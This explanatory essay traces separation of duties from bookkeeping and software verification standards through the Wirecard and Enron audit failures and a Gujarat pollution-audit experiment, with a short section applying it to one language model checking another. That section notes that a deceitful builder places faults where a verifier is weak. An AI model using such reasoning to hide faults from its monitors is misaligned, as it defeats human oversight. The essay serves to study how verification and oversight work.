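# Separating the builder from the verifier: from audit and code review to AI oversight

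## What separation of duties is and why it can work

Separation of duties is a rule that no single party may both carry out a task and approve it. Offices use it to protect money, hospitals to catch wrong doses, and engineers to find faults in aircraft and software before anyone depends on them. In each setting, a builder produces the work and a separate verifier judges whether it is right. Either can be a person, an organisation or an AI system.

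Bookkeeping is the plainest case. The Washington State Auditor's *Trust is not an internal control; segregating duties is* (2020) describes a new cashier at a county district court, called Sally. She steals cash on her first day and hides the theft by adjusting the account of the customer who paid it. Nobody reviews her work, so she continues undetected for years. The story is based on a real case in Washington State that ended in a prosecution.

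The adjustment let the theft go on so long. Suppose a customer pays a $200 fine in cash. If Sally takes the money and does nothing else, the court's books still show the debt, so the court sends another bill and the customer complains. If Sally can also mark the debt down to zero, no bill goes out and nobody has a reason to look. A longer guide from the same office, the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), lists this as a write-off scheme. Taking payments and adjusting accounts are both ordinary work, and the danger comes from giving both jobs to one person. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* states the general aim that nobody should be in a position to both commit and conceal an error or fraud.

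Bookkeepers therefore separate four duties: authorisation (approving transactions), custody (holding the money or goods), recording (making entries in the books) and reconciliation (comparing two records that should agree, such as the office's list of receipts and the bank's record of the deposit). In the Washington State Auditor's example, Robert takes cash from customers and carries it to the bank, but he cannot change the ledger. Angela makes the accounting entries, Michael checks that each day's deposit reached the bank in full and on time, and Beth signs cheques and authorises transfers. Angela, Michael and Beth never touch customers' payments, so if Robert keeps $200, he needs one of them to cover for him.

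Michael doesn't need much skill for this, because he only has to compare two figures. One of them comes from the bank, which Robert does not control. Michael also has no reason to keep quiet, because he can report a missing deposit without implicating himself.

### From the cash drawer to the computer

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for keeping stored information safe. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a mechanism that needs two keys to open is more robust than one that needs a single key. The paper credits this observation to R. Needham in 1973. Different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, so no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the mechanism. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people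 both give the correct command.

A second key gives its holder a veto, which is useful even if the holder knows nothing about what is in the box. But it doesn't establish that anything is right, because two officers can follow the rule exactly by turning their keys whenever someone tells them to, without checking anything.

In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, addressed verification more directly in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care less about keeping data secret than about keeping it correct, and built a model of security from accounting practice. Users in their model can change important data only by running approved procedures. Each procedure must take the data from one valid state to another, as a double-entry posting does when it changes two accounts by matching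 amounts. Somebody has to certify that each procedure does this, and Clark and Wilson's basic rule is that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. The rule means that it takes two people to commit fraud by approving a flawed procedure and then exploiting the flaw.

They apply the same thinking to a purchase, which they break into ordering the goods, recording their arrival, recording the invoice and authorising payment. A clerk who could do all four steps could pay a friend for goods that never arrived.

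In this model, the person who certifies a procedure compares it with a specification, a statement of what the work is supposed to do. Unlike a key-holder, a certifier can be honest and diligent and still fail by misjudging the procedure.

### Honest error and deceit

Saltzer and Schroeder's phrase puts accident and deception side by side, and separation of duties guards against both. They call for different protection, though.

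Honest mistakes and deceit call for different kinds of independence in a verifier. A builder who makes an honest mistake doesn't hide it, so the verifier misses it mainly by making the same mistake, perhaps because both learned from the same textbook or misread the same line of the specification. A verifier who approaches the problem differently is less likely to do this. A deceitful builder knows where the fault is, arranges the evidence around it, and may also have some hold over the verifier. Against deceit, it helps to have a verifier whom the builder cannot pay, steer or supply with all the facts. An inspector with excellent methods who will lose the contract if she reports a problem protects well against mistakes the builder would be glad to fix, but poorly against faults the builder wants left alone. An inspector with a secure salary who relies on the builder's own calculations can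 report a problem safely, but is likely to miss honest mistakes in those calculations.

The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, gives these protections exact names and defines independence by three parameters (IEEE, 2005).

Financial independence means that an organisation separate from the developers controls the verifier's budget. Otherwise a project that runs late can spend the verification money on development, and the verifier never finishes. NASA uses the same three parameters in its 2022 standard for software assurance, and adds that the verifier need not control the budget itself, as long as there is enough money to complete the work and nobody uses it to pressure the verifier.

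Managerial independence means the verifier belongs to a separate organisation and decides which parts of the system to examine, by what methods and when. It also reports its findings to the programme's managers without needing the developers' approval. Of these powers, choosing what to examine protects most against deceit, because a builder who can predict or direct the inspection can hide a fault where the verifier won't look.

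Technical independence means the verifier uses its own tools for testing and analysis, and people who took no part in the development. If the verifier and developer must share a tool, the verifier tests it first, because a fault in the tool could mask a fault in the software. IEEE also requires the verifier to "formulate its own understanding of the problem" and of how the proposed system solves it. Technical independence protects against honest error because people with a fresh viewpoint catch mistakes that those close to the work no longer see.

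Real arrangements have these qualities in different degrees. The standard describes five common ones:

| Form | Who verifies | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the project's lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
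| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built it | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, checking mainly that the team follows its procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form where a failure could kill people. The internal form has the advantage that the verifiers already know the system, but IEEE points out that they may share the assumptions or development environment that hid the error from the developers. IEEE has since revised the standard, and the current edition, IEEE (2025), replaced one from 2016.

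These definitions cover who the verifier is and whom it answers to, but not how it carries out a particular check. A check is independent if the verifier makes it without having heard the builder's answer or reasoning, and primed if the builder has first told the verifier what to expect. Adding up a column of figures afresh is an independent check, while running an eye down the column with the expected total in mind is a primed one. This distinction is separate from those in the table above. A colleague at the next desk can make an independent check, and an outside firm with its own budget can make a primed one. Hospital studies have examined this distinction closely for medicine doses.

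### How often both parties err on the same item

The value of a second party depends on whether its errors fall on the same items as the first party's, and the dependence has an exact form. Let the builder err on a share p₁ of items and the verifier on a share p₂. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is zero when an error by one tells nothing about the other and rises as they tend to err together. Then the share of items on which both err is

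p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the overlap beyond chance. If a party scores 1 on each item it gets wrong and 0 on each item it gets right, its score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation is, by definition, the overlap beyond chance divided by the product of the two parties' standard deviations, so the overlap beyond chance is the correlation times that product.

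Take 1,000 items, with a builder who errs on 10% of them and a verifier who errs on 5%. If the errors are independent, the verifier's 50 mistakes scatter at random and about 5 of them land on the builder's 100. Both parties err on 0.5% of items. At a correlation of 0.3 the figure is about 2.5%, or 25 items. The worst case is 5%, in which every one of the verifier's mistakes falls on an item that the builder also got wrong. It cannot go higher, because both parties cannot err together more often than the better one errs at all. (The correlation is then about 0.69. It cannot reach 1 when the two error rates differ.)

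The spread looks worse when measured by the miss rate, the share of faulty work that a verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier is 95% accurate in every case and catches a fault whenever it judges the item correctly. It then accepts 5 of the builder's 100 faulty items if its errors are independent of the builder's, 25 if the correlation is 0.3, and 50 in the worst case.

The formula also shows that a less accurate verifier can be nearly as useful if its errors are less correlated with the builder's. When a verifier errs on 15% of items with a correlation of 0.1, both parties are wrong on about 2.6% of items, nearly the same as with the verifier that errs on 5% with a correlation of 0.3. But a verifier chosen only for being different may make so many errors that the lower correlation gives no benefit.

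However, two parties can be wrong about the same item in different ways, and comparing their answers then reveals an error. Two parties who both make mistakes in a long calculation may well get different totals. But if both are wrong about whether a payment is valid, they will agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, including program code. The paper addresses the now common practice of having one model check another. When two models agree, nobody flags anything, and the agreement looks the same whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

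In the example above, the parties with error rates of 10% and 5% would agree on 86% of yes-or-no questions if their errors were independent, on about 90% at a correlation of 0.3, and on 95% in the worst case. Agreement rises as the check gets worse, so a manager who watched only the rate of agreement would think the check was improving.

So the correlation has to be measured, which normally requires a set of items whose right answers are already known. In day-to-day use nobody has those answers, which is why the check exists. It isn't safe to assume the correlation is zero, because separately written programs and separately developed language models both share more errors than they would by chance. Organisational separation cannot remove every cause of shared errors. If the specification is wrong, for example, a builder and a verifier who have never met will both make the same error by following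 it.

Gorbett and colleagues found one way to expose some of the errors that models share without knowing the right answers. They give each model two opposite claims, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that sixty-one is larger. A model that accepts both contradicts itself and must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true one. The method detects those 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4, because in each of them at least one model accepts only the false claim and so doesn't contradict itself. The method therefore gives a minimum for shared error but no useful maximum, and the minimum shrinks towards zero for models that have learned to be consistent.

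The reasoning so far assumes that errors are accidents that occur at a steady rate. A deceitful builder puts faults where it expects the verifier to be weak, so a correlation measured on honest mistakes is a poor guide to sabotage. Against such a builder, an unpredictable choice of what to inspect and evidence from outside the builder's control matter more than a good average score.

### What separation costs, and what collusion does to it

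Having a second party check the work takes time and wages, and the work has to wait until the check is finished. An independent check takes longer than a primed one, because the verifier has to redo some of the work before looking at the answer. Verifiers also reject or flag some correct work, and someone has to spend time settling each false alarm.

Small organisations have the most trouble separating duties. The Washington State Auditor notes that local governments with fewer than 20 or even 10 employees struggle to do it, and that in some offices one person does everything. As substitutes, the guide suggests having an elected official review the books, swapping oversight with a neighbouring town, or bringing in an accountant from time to time. For the court cashier, someone else can send customers statements of their accounts and ask them to call management with questions. Most of these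 substitutes detect a theft only after it happens, so they depend heavily on someone looking at the books or statements.

Large organisations can afford the staff but are still tempted to spend less on checking. A National Academies Press report on independent software verification argues that when an undiscovered error would be costly, a big change on a tight deadline calls for more checking, whatever the expense. It also observes that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut checking instead. Financial independence exists largely so that those managers don't make that decision.

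Collusion is harder to deal with because it defeats the rule outright. If Robert and Michael agree to split the money, neither will stop the other. The US Government Accountability Office sets the internal-control standards for federal agencies. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards* acknowledge that separating duties reduces the risk that managers override controls but "cannot absolutely prevent it", since two or more employees may act together. Clark and Wilson accepted the same limit and suggested choosing at random the people who perform an operation, so that conspirators could never count on being paired.

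In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), frauds by three or more people caused a median loss almost six times that of frauds by one person. This is what one would expect if partners can get past controls that stop a person acting alone. It does not prove that collusion causes the larger losses, though, because bigger schemes may need more people. The report draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, but includes only frauds that came to light.

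### What the verifier has to know

Michael could check Robert's deposit without being any better at handling cash. Similarly, the customer who reads her statement can check it even if she knows nothing about municipal accounting, because she knows what she paid. Both have independent understanding, meaning they know enough to judge whether a result is right from their own evidence rather than the builder's account. A reviewer who looked only at Sally's books would have been satisfied, because Sally had made them agree with each other.

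A verifier needs an independent understanding of the work but doesn't need to be able to build it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. The person who checks must know what multiplication is and which number the question named, but can be very bad at the search. Much work is harder to check than this. A reviewer may need nearly as much skill and time to judge a long program with a vague specification as the author needed to write it. Saltzer and Schroeder had this difficulty in mind when they put simplicity first among their principles, because line-by-line inspection of a protection mechanism succeeds only if the design is small. Even a substitute reviewer in a tiny office "must understand the risks being monitored", according to the Washington State Auditor.

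Company directors and regulators have always depended on specialists, so they have long faced the question of what a verifier must know to check work it could not have done itself. AI systems make this question more pressing. Coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and change software over many steps, can produce more code than a person has time to read, and some of it the person could not have written. A human reviewer, or a weaker model in the reviewer's place, cannot settle a doubt about such code by writing a better version. It has to get its evidence instead from tests it devised itself, a proof it can check step by step, or a source that the builder does not control.

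## Company accounts: what an outside auditor can verify, and what Enron and Wirecard showed

A company's accounts set out what it owns, what it owes and what it earned in the year. The managers, who are the builder in this case, prepare the accounts, and shareholders and lenders who cannot see inside the company rely on them. Managers have reasons to make the company look better than it is, so listed companies must hire an outside accountancy firm, the auditor, to act as verifier and give an opinion on the accounts.

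An auditor can check an airline's accounts without being able to run an airline, because its opinion covers only whether the accounts contain a material misstatement, which is an error or a lie big enough to change the decision of someone who relies on them. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty, since it examines only a small part of what the company did.

### How an audit works

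The auditor begins with a risk assessment, learning how the company makes its money and judging where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. A monthly rent payment is hard to get wrong and easy to check, so it deserves less suspicion than sales booked on the last day of the year by a manager whose bonus depends on the total. Under US standards, auditors should presume a risk of fraud in revenue and gather more evidence as the risk rises.

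Auditors can't check every transaction, so they take samples. Suppose a company issued 20,000 invoices and 5% of them are wrong. If the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the chance of picking at least one bad invoice is about 95%. In general, if a share p is bad and the auditor picks n, the chance of picking at least one bad invoice is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance hardly depends on the total number of invoices, so a sample of 60 would work as well for a company that issued two million, but it depends heavily on the share that are bad. If only 1% are bad, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including one, and the auditor needs about 300 invoices for a 95% chance.

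Random samples are poor at finding a single large fake. If one of the 20,000 invoices is a €50 million fake, a sample of 60 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Auditors therefore examine the biggest items one by one, or sample by value, which means treating the ledger as a long line of single euros, picking a euro at regular intervals and examining the invoice it belongs to. If they pick one euro in every million, they will examine every invoice of €1 million or more.

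All of this assumes that the auditor recognises a bad invoice. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad invoices in the sample, the 95% chance of detection in the first example falls to 78%. If the company has forged the invoice, the delivery note and the customer's signature, and the auditor checks only these, the chance of detection is zero however large the sample.

Recalculation has a similar limit. The auditor adds up the ledger again, works out the interest on a loan, or converts foreign sales at the published exchange rate. This independent check needs little beyond arithmetic, but it shows only that the totals follow from the entries, which may themselves be false.

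To find out whether the entries are true, the auditor needs evidence from outside the company. The classic way to get it is confirmation, in which the auditor writes to the bank to ask how much the company has on deposit, or to a customer to ask how much it owes. *AS 2310*, the confirmation rule of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires the auditor to choose the items and to send requests and receive replies directly. If a bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again, directly to the auditor. The auditor should also look for signs that someone has intercepted or altered a reply, such as an unfamiliar return address or a missing signature, and consider whether the person replying has a motive to mislead.

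Some request forms state the balance and ask the bank to agree with it, while others leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. According to the PCAOB, the blank form may give more reliable evidence because a clerk cannot simply agree with a printed figure. But fewer people reply to it because it takes more effort to answer. Choosing between a primed check and an independent one involves the same trade-off.

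The current US rule applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation*, the earlier rule required auditors to confirm what customers owed but not cash that other parties held for the company, although most auditors already confirmed that cash too. Auditors may now also look at the balance themselves, for example through read-only access to the bank's records.

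### How much the auditor must understand

Some figures rest on expertise that auditors don't have. For example, a company that has promised its staff pensions has to state what those promises are worth today. It asks an actuary to estimate how long people will live and how much the company must set aside, using a model that few auditors could build.

Auditing standards let the auditor rely on an actuary's work if certain conditions are met. When the actuary works for the company, US rules require the auditor to assess the actuary's qualifications and how far the company can influence the result. The auditor must also test the company data used in the model and evaluate whether the method is appropriate and the significant assumptions are reasonable. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher or the company's influence is stronger. When the auditor uses its own expert, the international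 standard (ISA 620) requires the auditor to understand the expert's field well enough to decide what the expert should do and evaluate whether the work is adequate. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

Suppose a company must pay $100 million in pensions in 20 years. At an interest rate of 5%, that promise is worth about $38 million today, and at 4% it is worth about $46 million. A company that wants to report a smaller debt therefore has a reason to prefer the higher rate. An auditor who understands compound interest can see how much the result depends on the rate. The auditor can also compare the rate with the yields on high-quality corporate bonds, which international accounting rules use to set it, and check the actuary's list of employees against the payroll. If 500 people are missing from the list, the actuary's answer will be wrong even if the actuary is excellent.

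So the profession asks the verifier to know enough to challenge the inputs and the main assumptions, but not to match the specialist's skill. A subtle mistake inside the model can therefore go undetected if the inputs are right and the answer looks plausible, which is one reason large audit firms employ their own actuaries.

### Wirecard: a confirmation from the wrong side

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the index of Germany's leading shares. Its auditor was EY, one of the "Big Four" accountancy firms. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash was missing, and it filed for insolvency within days.

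The money supposedly came from commissions owed by outside partners, which processed card payments for shops that Wirecard introduced to them. On paper this business brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*, and the insolvency administrator later concluded that it probably did not exist.

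Most of the commission never reached an account in Wirecard's own name. The partners supposedly paid it to a trustee in Singapore, who held it as security for any claims against Wirecard. KPMG's *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), the report of a special investigation for Wirecard's supervisory board, traced the payments for 2016 to 2018. KPMG received bank statements supporting €85 million in payments to accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For about €1 billion supposedly paid to the trustee, it received only letters in which the trustee stated the balance.

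A Singapore court has since convicted two men over such letters. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) describes 13 letters that the director of a small accounting company, Citadelle, issued between March 2016 and April 2018, stating that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion for Wirecard. The court found that the director meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and that he wanted to maintain a business relationship with two Wirecard executives and a British businessman, James O'Sullivan. It also found that O'Sullivan had instigated five of the letters. Prosecutors called him the middleman between the executives and the director, as Singapore Law Watch's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* reports. O'Sullivan said that someone had hacked his accounts.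 In January 2026 the court sentenced the director to ten years in prison and O'Sullivan to six and a half, and both said they would appeal.

Those letters concern earlier balances, and the €1.9 billion had a different set of confirmations. In late 2019 the Singapore trustee ended the relationship, and Wirecard appointed a law firm in the Philippines, which supposedly held the money at two Philippine banks. EY received confirmations in the banks' names, dated 16 and 17 March 2020. KPMG saw them but wanted its own, from the department in each bank that normally answers such requests. None had arrived when KPMG reported on 27 April, a delay it attributed to the pandemic, so it declined to say whether EY's were reliable. In mid-June EY told the German financial regulator that it had received false balance confirmations for €1.9 billion. One of the two banks, the Bank of the Philippine Islands,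 said that Wirecard was not its client and that a document presented by the auditor was spurious.

EY had given Wirecard clean opinions for almost a decade by then. The German parliament appointed investigators from another accountancy firm, Rödl & Partner, to find out how that had happened. Their *Addendum II* (2021) covers the 2018 audit, the last that EY completed. The trustee's letter for that year left out the account numbers, which earlier letters had included, and the audit file contains no sign that anyone asked why. The working papers also don't show that the trustee sent the letter directly to EY. The same trustee was listed in the records as company secretary of one of the partners that owed Wirecard money, and the file contains no sign that EY looked into the possible conflict of interest. EY also tried to match payments to invoices, but in the end relied on the trustee's letter.

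Rödl & Partner treated undocumented audit work as work not done, and gave no verdict on the audit as a whole. EY accurately described the affair as an elaborate fraud with participants in several countries, but recognizing the warning signs did not require any knowledge of payment technology. A partner that owed Wirecard about €278 million at the end of 2018 had paid it only about €15 million that year. Two contracts to buy software from different partners had the same price and technical description, and one named the wrong company.

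German standards already required the auditor to understand the business. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags*, the investigators' main report, reduces a business model to what a company offers, how it delivers it and how it earns money from it. For the partner business, EY could answer the last two questions only from documents that came from Wirecard, the partners or the trustee. The file contained much evidence, but all of it depended on the honesty of the same small group of people, and more letters from them could not make up for the lack of a reply from a bank.

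### Enron: what the auditor knew and what it earned

Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships that were independent on paper. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships and profited from them.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, knew a good deal about this. It charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnership deals, on top of its normal audit fee. In February 2001 a group of its senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. According to a record of the meeting, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and Enron's reliance on deals to meet its targets, and noted that fees could one day reach $100 million a year. A few weeks later, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house accounting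 expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's methods, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

Andersen had given way before, in its audit for 1997, when it proposed corrections of $51 million, about half of Enron's profit that year. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen decided the amount was not material and signed. But Enron did hide some things. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had concealed a side agreement which, if disclosed, would have forced it to include one important partnership in its accounts.

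In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole probably didn't need the money. But the partner in charge of the Enron account depended on that one client for his standing in the firm.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and colleagues argued that auditors who favor a client usually sincerely believe they are being fair, rather than knowingly choosing fees over the truth. They call this moral seduction. Auditors who want to keep a client accept welcome evidence easily and look for flaws in unwelcome evidence. The first concession is small, but the next year's auditor must either repeat it or admit that last year's opinion was wrong, so concessions grow without anyone deciding to cheat.

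Related experiments by some of the same researchers support the first step. People playing the seller's auditor valued a company higher than people playing the buyer's auditor who read the same papers, even when they earned more for being accurate. If the theory is right, the threat of prison does little, because it deters only people who know they are doing wrong. The remedy would then have to change whom the auditor depends on.

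The threat of losing its reputation did not prevent Andersen's failure at Enron. This counts against the older view that reputation keeps auditors honest because a firm that sells trust would be foolish to risk it for one client. The penalty was real. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, after its staff had shredded Enron documents, and it soon gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but that was too late to save the firm. The Enron record does not fit moral seduction perfectly either, since the partners at the February meeting discussed the conflicts openly. They may have known about the conflicts and still misjudged how much they were affected by them.

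### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Previously, a company's managers often chose the auditor in practice. The Act makes the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. This committee is a group of board members who may not take consulting or other fees from the company.

The Act also bans audit firms from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuations, actuarial work and internal audit. A firm that designs the accounting system and then audits its output is checking its own work. Tax advice is still allowed if the audit committee approves it. The audit firm can stay for decades, but the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over to colleagues after five years so that someone new examines the accounts.

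Under the Act, the company still pays its auditor, and the audit committee is part of the company, so an auditor who upsets the client can still lose the work. The Act moved control of the fee to a more neutral part of the client but not outside it, so the auditor is still not financially independent by the engineering standard's definition. A field experiment in Gujarat later tested what happens when somebody else pays.

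It did create an outside inspector, the PCAOB. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for it, so audit firms cannot cut off its funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and others that audit listed companies at least every three years. Its inspectors pick finished audits and read parts of each file. PCAOB's *2025 Inspections Procedures* make clear that the firm has no influence over the choice. The headline figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

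| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These figures don't measure how often auditors miss false accounts. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many companies had false accounts, which inspectors don't know. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors have only the auditor's file and the company's public statements, with no direct access to the company's managers or books.

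An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit firms' trade body, reports one corrected set of accounts among the 312 audits inspected in 2025. An auditor can also follow every required procedure and still accept a good forgery, leaving inspectors a file that looks in order. Suppose four of 100 audited companies have false accounts. If the auditors accept three of those four because of good forgeries, and do sloppy work on eight honest companies, the deficiency rate is 8%, but the miss rate, the share of false accounts accepted, is 75%.

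The inspected audits are not a representative sample either. Of the 64 EY audits inspected in 2025, inspectors chose 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. Finding no deficiencies in the 12 random audits is weak reassurance, because by the sampling formula a firm with deficiencies in 22% of its audits would still have none in a random sample of 12 about one time in twenty.

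The fall in 2025 may have more than one cause. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that better audits probably don't explain all of it. The earlier trend pointed to a Big Four rate of 14% to 17%, but the actual rate was 8%, and the post estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that a drop that large from 2024 was random. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The post suggests that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

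At EY, inspectors chose the same number of audits by each method in 2024 and 2025, so a shift towards random selection cannot explain the fall there. The inspectors could still have picked easier cases among the risky ones, or judged them more leniently. The public can't tell, because the law keeps draft findings and the firms' objections confidential. But a firm may show them to its clients' audit committees, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog urges those committees to ask what changed between the draft and the published report.

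## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. A private audit firm visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, samples its waste water and chimney smoke, and reports the readings to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The state's High Court ordered these audits in 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Here the factory is the builder and the auditor is the verifier. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as companies pay their financial auditors.

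The rules required each audit team to have four people with relevant degrees, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the Board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But hardly anyone trusted the results. In a Harvard teaching case, HKS Case Program (2016), an official at the Board recalls suspecting some auditors but having "no proof". Factory owners sued to end the audits, complaining that the Board never did anything with the reports, and lost in 2010.

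Audits were so cheap that many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, and both auditors and factories said that a factory could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000. Auditing a textile mill properly cost about 40,000.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the Board in 2009 and 2010, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The sample was 473 factories, mostly textile mills, in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery assigned 233 of them to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old system.

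The new scheme made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each factory by lot, and the factory had to accept it.
- **Central payment.** A pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- **Rechecks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
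- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The researchers compared each auditor's readings with the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports in both groups with a second measurement, which inspectors of company audits don't have.

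### Too many readings just below the limit

The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, including 73% that were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat readings, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

Readings can cluster just below a limit without fraud if factories clean their smoke just enough to pass, or if officials set the limit where most factories can meet it. But the repeat readings would then have clustered there too, and they didn't. Factories also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their filters harder that day. But factories in the new scheme knew the date as well, and most of the gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat readings disappeared for them.

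The figures for all pollutants together show how much changed:

| | Old system | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Approximate miss rate | 65% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The miss rates are calculated from the other rows. Under the old system, about 44 in every 100 readings were actually over the limit, and auditors passed 29 of those. The calculation assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit. If they sometimes did, the true miss rates were higher.

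Some false reporting continued under the new scheme. Auditors still put 39% of soot and dust readings in the band just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that band.

### The same audit firms under two sets of rules

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new scheme than at factories under the old system. Across all firms, the difference was 15 points, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme.

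A firm had the same qualifications and methods in both groups. It already knew how to measure pollution, so training would not have fixed the problem. The result also counts against the idea that higher pay makes auditors more honest simply by making them better off, since a firm could spend its extra income on audits in either group.

The comparison follows firms rather than individuals, so a firm could have sent its more careful staff to the factories where it expected rechecks. A stricter comparison, of how far each firm's readings fell short of the repeat readings, points the same way. But it uses far fewer readings, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 12% of the time.

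### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the factories. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new scheme than at the others. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary. One common test of waste water measures how much oxygen microbes use to break down the waste. Among factories whose water received no further treatment, the average was 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations on that test would be about 43 milligrams per litre.

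Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them stayed above the limit. Honest reports had the most effect on these factories because the Board was more likely to punish them severely. When it found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's power, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

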